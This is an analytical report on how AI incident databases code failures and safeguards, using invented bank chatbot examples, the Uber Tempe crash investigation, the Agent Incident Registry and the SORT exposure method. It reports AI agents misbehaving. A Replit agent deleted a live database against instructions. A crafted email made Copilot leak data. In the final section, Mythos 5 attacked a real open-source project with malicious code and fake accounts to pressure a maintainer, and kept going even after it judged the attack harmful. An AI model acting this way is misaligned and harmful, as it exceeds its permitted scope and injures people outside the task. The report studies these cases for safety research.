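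The 72 unlabelled incidents may not divide between the designs in the same way as the 48 labelled ones. Assuming that they do gives the right answer in this example, but the same 48 labels could also arise if each design had 60 incidents, a rate of 12% for both. A chatbot that gives away an account by itself makes a better story than one that passes the thief on to an employee who is then fooled, so journalists might describe the design in 40 of the 60 incidents with design A and in only 8 of the 60 with design B. The assumption would then produce a difference of 16 percentage points between two designs with the same rate.

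Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, worked out bounds for this kind of problem, in which a researcher knows every case's outcome but not always its group. Their version is harder than the chatbot example because they don't assume the researcher knows each group's size. They stress that assumptions about missing data can't be tested, because the data needed to test them are missing.

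In their employment example, such an assumption implies that people with missing answers were more likely to have jobs than people who answered. Of the 6,812 people in a US survey sample, 5,556 gave their employment status in 1991, and 78% of those were employed. Without any assumption about the others, the true share was between 63.6% and 82.1%. Horowitz and Manski got 79.6% when they applied the survey's own weights, which are supposed to correct for missing answers. For that figure to be right, about 87% of the people with missing answers must have had jobs, but another study of the survey had found lower employment among people who dropped out.

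Weaker assumptions can narrow the range without reducing it to one number. If a researcher is confident only that journalists describe design A at least as readily as design B, then design A can't have had more than 100 incidents. The top of the range falls from +20.8 points to +16, and the bottom stays at −8, so the researcher still doesn't know which design has the higher rate. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) develops a method based on assumptions about the direction of a relationship, which are easier to defend than assumptions about its exact size. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) combines the bounds for many voting precincts with a regression model. For most of the datasets tested, the new bounds were much narrower on average than Duncan and Davis's and still contained the true figure.

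Checking the bounds can also overturn a result that looked secure. In *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates*, Fankhauser and Peled (2026) re-examined a link between on-time graduation from high school and discount rates, which measure how strongly people prefer money now to money later. The original experiment revealed only a range for each person's discount rate. A conventional analysis that used the midpoint of each range gave an effect of −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.152 to −0.020. When the researchers allowed each person's rate to be anywhere in its range, the interval widened to between −0.226 and 0.020, which includes zero, so the data no longer established a link. They cite Manski's law of decreasing credibility, which says that stronger assumptions can lead to more informative conclusions, but that fewer people have reason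 to believe them.

### When the mix of designs changes

Class totals can also mislead about trends. Suppose many of the banks switch designs, and a year later 200 chatbots have design A and 800 have design B. Neither design has improved, and their rates are still 20% and 4%. But the number of incidents falls from 120 to 72, with 40 from design A and 32 from design B.

The banks' choice of design reduced the number of customers who lost money. Someone who saw only the total might think that suppliers had made each chatbot safer, but a bank that kept design A would face the same risk as before. The total can fall even if both designs get worse. If the rates rose to 25% and 5%, the new mix of designs would produce 90 incidents, still a quarter fewer than in the first year.

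Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call the underlying relationship an accounting identity. For the chatbots, it is:

class rate = (share with design A × rate of A) + (share with design B × rate of B)

The class rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% in the first year and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2% in the second. It can change because of the shares, the rates within the class, or both.

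A regulator would face the same problem in predicting the effect of steering banks towards design B. Cho and Manski discuss predictions of this type, in which the mix of groups changes but the rate for each group stays the same. If the regulator knew only that the original mix had produced 120 incidents, it could predict only that moving 300 chatbots from design A to design B would lead to between 48 and 192 incidents, which is anything from a 60% fall to a 60% rise.

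Two years of totals seem to offer a way out. If each design has the same rate in both years, there are two equations and two unknowns:

500 × rate of A + 500 × rate of B = 120

200 × rate of A + 800 × rate of B = 72

The only solution is 20% for design A and 4% for design B. These are the true rates, and the researcher found them without any design labels. Researchers can therefore learn about designs from class labels if they know how many chatbots had each design in each year and if the rates stayed constant.

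Goodman, who described this method in 1953, warned that it works only "in very special circumstances" (quoted by Cho and Manski). If both designs had become worse by a quarter, the totals would be 120 and 90, and the same equations would give 17% for design A and 7% for design B. Those figures are wrong for both years, and the researcher could not tell this from the totals.

Other assumptions fit the original totals just as well, and we can't tell from the totals which is right. If the two designs had the same rate as each other in each year, that rate was 12% in the first year and 7.2% in the second. Cho and Manski give a similar example with two invented precincts. If each racial group supported the Democrat at the same rate in both precincts, that rate was 19% for Black voters and 78% for white voters. If both groups voted alike within each precinct, the Democrat won 60% of each group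 in one precinct and 51% in the other.

Such an inference can even get the direction of a relationship wrong. Using 1930 census data, Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, found that people born abroad were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States, with a correlation of 0.118. But the correlation between the share of foreign-born people and the share of illiterate people was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine larger regions, presumably because immigrants had settled in places where most people could read. Grouping can also exaggerate a real relationship. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions.

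Kuriwaki and McCartan give a political example. In North Carolina in 1968, the segregationist presidential candidate George Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents, even though hardly any Black voters supported him. White voters in those counties supported him more than white voters elsewhere did, probably in reaction to new civil rights laws.

Comparisons between chatbots in different countries could fail in the same way. Thieves might concentrate on countries where many banks use design A and then attack every bank there, including those with design B. An analyst who assumed that design B is equally risky everywhere would attribute the extra incidents to design A. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on election data with known answers, and all the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted.

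### A test with real incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' securities filings, and their results are evidence of how much wider categories can hide. They varied the breadth of risk categories, not technology classes, so the results apply to the claim about chatbots only by analogy.

Besides the 24 risk types and the seven broad domains, the researchers tried a still broader rule, under which a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure. A carmaker that had warned investors about crashes would then get credit for having disclosed a risk of disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues report these shares of undisclosed incidents at the three levels:

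| Level of detail | All incidents | System failures | Harms to social systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Seven risk domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Wider categories can add matches but can't remove any, so the shares could only fall or stay the same. Using the seven domains made almost no difference for system failures, which include errors and security attacks, because companies that hadn't disclosed the specific type of failure had rarely disclosed anything else in the same domain. The share fell much more for harms to social systems, where grouping hid large differences in how companies treat the risks. One domain combined disinformation and surveillance with cyberattacks and fraud, and another combined the concentration of power with job losses.

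The gap between the two kinds of harm shrank from 65 points to 25 and then to 13, but it never changed direction. Less was lost here than in the chatbot example, where the direction was unknown. The researchers could still see the gap only because they kept the detailed risk type for each incident and widened just the rule for matching it to a filing. If the incidents had been labeled only "AI harm", the bottom row would contain a single figure, 26%.

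The study also gives a reason not to make categories as narrow as possible. Its 24 types come from a collection of 1,725 more specific risks, but company filings are often too vague to match with incidents at that level of detail. Microsoft, for instance, warned investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Almost half of the valid matches in a sample rested on such general statements. With narrower categories, a missing match might mean only that the company had described the risk in general terms. Allmendinger and colleagues call this a balance between fidelity and interpretability. They conclude that 24 types is the coarsest level that keeps harms to social systems separate from the risks that companies do disclose.

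Even those types can be too broad. One of them, lack of robustness, includes both failures of Tesla's cars and the poor performance of robots in its factories. Tesla's warnings about its cars therefore counted as disclosure of the problem with the robots.

### Why keep broad classes?

Broad labels make databases easier to compare. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both have a label for chatbots, so a researcher can find the Instagram takeovers in either one. Matching records would be much harder if each database used its own codes for account permissions and identity checks. Broad labels also help researchers find the records they need. Before sorting 120 chatbot incidents by design, a researcher has to pick them out from thousands involving cars, cameras and fake videos.

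Narrow groups can also contain too few cases. If coders divided the 120 incidents by two designs, three kinds of identity check and twelve suppliers, they would have 72 groups averaging fewer than two incidents each, and one more theft could double a group's rate. Horowitz and Manski found that missing data usually cause much more uncertainty than random sampling does, except in small samples, which very fine codes produce.

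Fine-grained codes can also make missing data a bigger problem. In Horowitz and Manski's survey, the unemployment rate was between 5.0% and 26.3% for the whole population, and between 3.8% and 36.0% for white men. The range was wider for white men because missing answers made up a larger share of the people who might belong to that smaller group. Similarly, someone studying chatbots that can change accounts and that skip identity checks needs records with both fields filled in.

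Broad labels may also outlast a product. If a supplier renames AskBank or withdraws version 3.2, the label "chatbots" will still connect its incidents with those of its successors. But technology classes also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technologies in use before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories every few years would keep them meaningful but make years harder to compare.

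Some descriptions of design choices may stay useful for longer than classes of technology. "Can change account details without a person's approval" could describe a bank's website from 2005, a chatbot from 2026 or an AI agent that doesn't exist yet. The AI Incident Database's label "automated account recovery systems" has the same advantage.

These are good reasons to keep a broad class in every record, but not to leave out the design. Sidhu and colleagues note that a database can use several classification schemes at once. Researchers can add separate counts for designs A and B to get the total for chatbots, but if they have only the total, they can't work out the count for each design without going back to the sources or making an assumption.

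## Would finer codes show whether a safeguard works?

If a database added a field for designs A and B, editors might still have to enter "unknown" in many records, because they often write "chatbots" when the source article gives little more detail. The coarse label may therefore be a symptom of the other two obstacles, thin sources and the lack of a comparison group. If so, finer codes would add little information.

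### What the sources leave out

Turri and Dzombak raised the problem of sources that lack detail in 2022, when the AI Incident Database held little more than 1,000 reports. Their *Why We Need to Know More* found that three public databases concentrated on an incident's sector and location, and missed critical information about causes, impacts and responses. The paper distinguishes the observable features of a failure from its underlying factors. In the bank's case, the customer can see that the chatbot gave an account to a thief. To find out why, an investigator may need material that reporters seldom get: the system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and a log of its retraining and updates.

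AI agents have more parts that can fail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups: how people built and configured it, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in its reasoning. The bank's chatbot may have had an instruction to help anyone who had lost access to their email. The software that sends the codes may have been down that day. Or both may have been fine, and the chatbot wrongly accepted the thief's story. A news article about the theft could read the same in all three cases. Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to make them available to investigators on request.

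Sometimes even the developer isn't sure what caused an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. The company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, so no coder could have filled in a "cause" field with confidence.

Since 2022, the coding schemes have changed more than the sources. The AI Incident Database's editors now have detailed rules for naming the systems involved, and newer schemes include organisational decisions and safeguards. Some governments have begun to require reports, but the public sees little of them. California's law, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, apply to a few developers of the most advanced models. Both laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires public disclosure.

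*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, still describes causes as hard to determine from observable features. The suggested remedies have hardly changed: government oversight, anonymous reporting, and documentation of AI systems before anything goes wrong. A post on the AI Incident Database's website attributes the problem to incentives, because the companies best able to understand a failure are also the most reluctant to document it.

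A draft plan called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would give investigators much better evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan comes from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco. Members would report certain security incidents and near misses involving AI agents, and preserve the prompts, tool calls and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent, which has access to everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

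With such a record, an investigator could probably tell which of the three explanations of the bank theft was right. Outsiders might not be able to, because members would first report in confidence and publish a factual account only "when appropriate". SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details.

### A registry with fields for safeguards

The Agent Incident Registry is a good test of whether better fields are enough, because its coders already record how independently the agent acted and whether someone got past the safeguard, as well as the mechanism and the safeguard itself.

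For *The Agent Incident Registry*, researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record must have a source the researchers could open and a supporting word-for-word quotation. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source. Where the sources don't mention a safeguard, the coder enters "unknown" rather than "none".

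The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry codes this as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm to a customer.

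One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, and accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently, so the researchers report no kappa. The review would still have caught omissions and obvious mistakes.

The registry's makers also have a commercial interest in finding that agents are dangerous without safeguards. They work for the software company Anaconda (2026), which announced on 4 August that it had bought the registry's publisher, Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools. The paper declares this as a conflict of interest that could affect how records are collected and coded.

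The researchers nevertheless left safeguard outcomes out of their analysis and drew no conclusions about how well safeguards work, because the sources didn't report these outcomes in 390 of the 487 records (80%). Without further assumptions, the share of records in which a safeguard failed could therefore lie anywhere in a range 80 percentage points wide. The field for the agent's access to tools was "unknown" in all 487 records.

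The registry's website makes the data look more complete than the paper does. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists the presence and outcome of guardrails among the facts "coded on every record", and suggests that security teams use the registry to learn which guardrail was present and whether it held. This is consistent with the paper only if "unknown" counts as a code. A security team relying on the website's description would expect about five times as many usable records as there are.

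So the worry about thin sources is justified, at least for safeguards in agent incidents. People looked for information to fill the field, and 80% of the records had none. The field was still worth having, because nobody could have calculated that figure without it.

Other fields in the registry were more useful. They showed that 92 failures involved no attacker and that 87 of these caused real harm. The researchers compared these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents, and found that every test case involved an attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test whether an agent might delete a database by mistake. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a test leaves something out, regardless of how common such mistakes are.

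### Why realised harm seems to rise with autonomy

One result that looks like evidence about a safeguard comes from 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself acted. The researchers sorted these records by how independently the system acted. An "assistant" helps with something the user is doing. An "approval-gated copilot" needs a person's confirmation before a consequential step. A "semi-autonomous" agent takes several such steps within a task a person has given it, and a "fully autonomous" agent keeps running without anyone approving its actions.

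The share of records with realised harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. It is tempting to conclude that human approval prevents harm. The researchers warn against this, and their more detailed counts show why:

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
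| Records with realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Real attacks and accidents | 7 | 2 | 52 | 33 |
| Realised harm among these | 6 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations | 76 | 23 | 117 | 26 |
| Realised harm among these | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At every level of autonomy, most of the real attacks and accidents in the table caused harm (78 of 94 overall), while almost no vulnerability reports or demonstrations did. The share of records involving harm rises with autonomy mainly because real events make up 8% of the records on assistants but 56% of those on fully autonomous agents. For approval-gated copilots, the registry has only two real events, both of which caused harm, and it does not count the times a person rejected the agent's request.

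The shares also depend on who publishes. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without those 75, the overall share with realised harm would be 31% instead of 24%, even though the number of records with realised harm would be the same.

For the full catalogue, the researchers recalculated the shares as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of real events, vulnerability reports and demonstrations. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. These data are compatible with a large effect of autonomy, a small one or none, because some of the groups are tiny and the adjustment could hide a real effect. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, accidents will make up more of their records, and evening out the mix will remove part of the difference being measured.

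### Safeguards that work leave few records

The missing clicks on "no" are part of a wider problem. When a built-in safeguard works as designed, like the robot's automatic shutdown, the AI Incident Database usually has no record of it. Atherton and McGregor's rules do accept a near miss in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, because the employee is independent of the system. Under similar rules, a failed attack can qualify if a real target was in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance saved it, but editors aren't meant to include every blocked probe.

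Suppose 1,000 thieves try the story about the lost email address on chatbots that require a code sent to the old address. The check stops all but ten, who have also broken into the customers' old email accounts. The database might record those ten thefts but would usually leave out the 990 failed attempts, so someone who read only the records would think the check failed every time.

Under the rule, a problem caught by an alert employee can also enter the database as a near miss, but the same problem caught by software usually can't. A comparison of human and automated safeguards based on these records would therefore favour the humans, regardless of which worked better. The boundary of the AI system is also unclear, because the guide's definition can include human operators and workflows. If the bank requires an employee to approve every change of address, one editor might treat the approval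 as an outside intervention and another as a built-in safeguard.

The rule makes sense for people who maintain a database. Chatbots refuse bad requests all the time, and a collection of every refusal would be useless for finding the cases where something went wrong. But the rule also leaves the database without its own comparison group.

Incident databases can also miss failures. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record and report it. The people running the database then have to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Small differences at each stage multiply. If half the incidents reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database, compared with almost 12% if 70% passed.

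A dramatic failure at a well-known American company is usually more likely to enter an incident dataset than a credit-scoring error in a country with few reporters. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. Of these, 123 named contributors made 4,932, mostly after coming across an article, so what the database records depends partly on what those contributors read.

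### Thirty incidents with the safeguard, ten without

In another invented example, the sources are perfect, so coders know whether the chatbot had an identity check in each of a year's 40 chatbot thefts. It had a check in 30 cases and no check in the other 10. The check seems useless, or even harmful, since three-quarters of the thefts happened despite it.

Then someone counts the chatbots. Of 1,000 deployments, 970 have the check:

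| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments with a theft | 30 | 10 |
| All deployments | 970 | 30 |
| Rate | 3.1% | 33% |

Chatbots without the check had a theft almost eleven times as often as those with it. The 40 incident records are the same as before, and they would also be the same if only 500 of the 1,000 chatbots had the check. The theft rate would then be 6% with the check and 2% without it.

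Incidents are less common with the check only if its share of deployments is higher than its share of incidents, which here is 75%. If 750 chatbots had the check, both groups would have an incident rate of 4%. However finely someone codes the incident records, nobody can tell from them whether the real share of deployments is above or below 75%.

A theft rate of 3.1% with the check and 33% without it still doesn't prove that the check prevents thefts, because banks that pay for an identity check may also pay for other protection. Suppose 910 of the 970 chatbots with the check belong to banks that also have a fraud team, and these chatbots had ten thefts. The other 60 belong to banks without a fraud team and had 20 thefts. The 30 chatbots without the check all belong to banks without a fraud team and had ten thefts. Among banks without a fraud team, the theft rate is therefore one in three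 with or without the check.

The check therefore made no difference among banks without a fraud team. The overall gap arose because nearly all the banks with the check also had a fraud team. This is an example of confounding, where another difference between the two groups affects the result.

Confounding can also make a good safeguard look bad. Banks may add the check because thieves keep targeting them, so chatbots with the check may face more attacks than those without it. A bank that checks identities probably also keeps better logs and therefore discovers more of its thefts.

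The number of deployments is a convenient denominator, but one bank's chatbot may face thousands of thieves while another faces none. For an identity check, a better denominator would be the number of attempts to get past it. The bank could estimate this by counting the emailed codes that nobody entered, but some of those would belong to honest customers who had lost access to their email.

### Estimating exposure with SORT

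Mengesha and colleagues try to work around the missing denominators with a method that draws on epidemiology. They start with a four-part question, called SORT, that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For the bank's chatbot, the question might be "Among banks' customer-support chatbots that receive requests to change an email address, how many give an account to a thief per year?" Writing the question down forces the analyst to decide what counts as exposure before looking at the number of incidents.

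The analyst then estimates the amount of harm (H) and exposure (E) in two periods. If an authoritative source has the figures, they use those. Otherwise they combine partial sources, or ask experts for a plausible range if there are no usable figures. The change in the rate of harm is:

change in rate = (H in period 2 / H in period 1) / (E in period 2 / E in period 1)

A result below 1 means that harm has grown more slowly than exposure, or fallen faster. Under this method, a trend is "mitigating" if the rate falls while exposure rises, "escalating" if both rise, "concentrating" if the rate rises while exposure falls, and "receding" if both fall. The labels describe the direction of change, so a harm with a "mitigating" trend can still affect more people every year.

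The main case study concerns how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm included a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The incident databases were of little help in estimating this number. A language model found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 records covered broad patterns of chatbot use instead of single cases. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

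The researchers therefore built their estimates from other sources, above all from OpenAI. The company had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also published test results from which the researchers estimated how often ChatGPT responded badly: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied these figures to all chatbots in the United States:

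| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The total number of bad responses rose but the rate per conversation fell, so the trend counts as "mitigating". The researchers also ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

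The case study shows how misleading raw incident counts can be, but it is weak evidence that chatbots became safer. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates, so dividing by the number of conversations again returns an average of those rates. The apparent improvement is therefore OpenAI's own test result, applied to competitors that may have improved less or not at all. The simulation doesn't capture this problem because it treats harm and exposure as separate estimates.

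OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. A bad response doesn't necessarily injure anyone, so we can't tell from the figures how many people were worse off after reading one.

The method works better where someone has to report the harm. NHTSA's data included 537 relevant crash reports for automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

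The 2025 mileage depends on an assumed value for Waymo's share of all automated driving, which is the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. Using just one of these figures would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still lower than in 2024. NHTSA's rule change of June 2025 is a more serious concern, because fewer duplicate reports could account for part of the fall.

Even a reliable fall in the rate wouldn't show which safeguard caused it. As with the banks that switched designs, the rate for the whole class can fall because a safer company gained market share or because the cars moved to easier roads. Mengesha and colleagues read a "mitigating" trend as a sign that existing safeguards are working, but that is one of several possible explanations.

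### When the method gives no answer

Under SORT, the analyst gives no estimate and classes the trend as "unclassifiable" if the top of the plausible range for harm or exposure is more than 100 times the bottom, or if experts can't agree on a range. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding, because it identifies a harm for which the public data are inadequate. The analyst also shouldn't infer a trend from the incident databases when there are fewer than three full matches in either period. The AI Incident Database's two matches for 2024 in the self-harm study fall below that limit.

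Three of the worked cases ended without a classification. For wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, campaigners had documented only a few cases a year, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years. The true number of wrongful arrests could be almost anywhere between those figures.

For AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, the best available data showed that breaches fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and changes in who contributed data. For deepfake investment scams, complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. However, older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation, and nobody knows how many people saw a scam and ignored it.

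Exposure is especially hard to measure for the attacks and the scams because they are deliberate. Waymo has a reason to publish its mileage, but thieves don't report their failed attempts. The same problem applies to the theft from the bank's customer. An identity check is meant to stop people who hide what they are doing, so the attempts it blocks are among the hardest for outsiders to count.

### What a new field can and can't fix

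Coding does lose some information about safeguards, such as the bypassed identity check in the OECD's summary of the Instagram takeovers. A safeguard field would make such details searchable. Even without a denominator, an engineer could then collect the cases in which attackers got past an identity check, read how they did it and test a new chatbot against the same tricks.

To find out whether the check reduces thefts, the engineer would need facts that no incident record contains, however many fields it has. If a source doesn't mention the check, adding a field for it to the database won't supply the missing information. The database would also still leave out the 990 thieves who gave up and the chatbots that nobody attacked.

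Of the problems beyond coding, finer codes could help only with confounding. If the records noted whether each bank had a fraud team, an analyst could compare banks that were alike in that respect, as in the invented example. But that comparison worked only because the 960 deployments without a theft were labelled in the same way as the 40 with one. Turri's slides suggest linking incident reports to public registers of AI systems, mainly to trace a system's history and catch early warning signs. If such a register also listed each system's safeguards, it could supply the missing data on deployments without incidents.

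## Which records identify the design choice or safeguard that failed?

For a few incidents, investigators have had almost all the evidence that incident records usually lack. In the best-known case, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. After the crash, Uber gave the NTSB the car's sensor data, software data and camera video. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this material to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash, sometimes in steps of a tenth of a second.

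### Detection and braking in Tempe

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never identified her as a pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

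Those switches mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It therefore kept predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way, and detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

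Even then, the car didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over, but the car gave no alert. Uber had also limited the system's braking to roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If braking within this limit could no longer prevent a collision, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

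The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its own system was driving. According to the two companies, the two systems' radars would have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

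### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from an inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in about the last three minutes. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. The streaming records and the tablet's data contradicted her. Someone with only her account might have concluded that the tablet was a dangerous distraction and recommended redesigning it.

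The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's managers could watch recordings from inside the cars but seldom did unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

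The NTSB's list of contributing factors therefore includes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). It also includes Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing.

A 2022 study by Macrae, which Richards and colleagues summarise, identified 24 sources of risk from reports on the crash. They fall under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could know) and cultural. Few other AI incidents have public investigation reports that could support such a list.

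### What three labels would convey

A record that reads "automated driving system; Uber; pedestrian" would be accurate. It names the type of system, the company that both developed and deployed it, and the kind of person it harmed. But an engineer who saw only those labels might guess that the car hadn't detected Herzberg and decide to buy better sensors. The NTSB's findings point to other repairs, and Uber had made all of these by the time the report came out:

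| Safeguard | Its condition before the crash | Uber's later change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of people's paths | Ignored crossings outside crosswalks and discarded past positions | Allowed for such crossings and kept past positions |
| Uber's emergency braking | Waited one second, then braked hard only if it could prevent the crash | Braked at once, even if only to soften the impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched off | Left on |
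| Operator's attention | Recorded on video, but rarely checked | Monitored in real time |
| Second operator | Removed | Restored |

Instead of a yes-or-no field called "safeguard failed", a more useful field would have separate options for safeguards that were missing, switched off, badly designed or unused. In the Tempe crash, Uber had switched off Volvo's braking, and Uber's own braking worked as designed but the design was flawed. Coders could record this with little guesswork. For most incidents, they would have to enter "unknown", as the coders of the Agent Incident Registry usually did for the outcome of safeguards.

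Knowing the condition of every safeguard doesn't show which one would have changed the outcome. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. That version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several parts of the software, so the simulation can't show which change was needed. Volvo's simulation is more informative about a single safeguard because it tested emergency braking alone.

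Later driving couldn't have answered the question either. When Uber resumed testing, it drove only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the lower speed might have explained an absence of serious crashes.

### Replaying an agent's attack

Investigators can rerun an incident involving an AI agent more directly than a car crash, if they have the model and its logs. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing whether agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer refused, and the institute found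 no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious explanation, that the model made a mistake and would have stopped if it had known the target was real. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers went back to the moment just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

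After the researchers added about four pieces of extra information, most of the model's answers described the attack as one that would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. Yet even with all 16 pieces, the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

In the replay, a lack of information about the maintainer was not what kept the attack going, while an explicit ban made a large difference. This is much stronger evidence about causes than a database label, because the researchers changed the information themselves and could see what happened without it. But with 25 runs, the true attack rate under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban also came after the attack had begun and concerned that attack in particular, so a general rule at the start of the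 task might work better or worse.

The replay also differed from the incident because the researchers replaced misleading terms with neutral ones in every run. The original summary, for example, called real people "personas". The researchers suspect that training favoured completing tasks over weighing evidence, but they had no detailed information about the training and call their evidence relatively indirect.

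### Coding causes without an investigation

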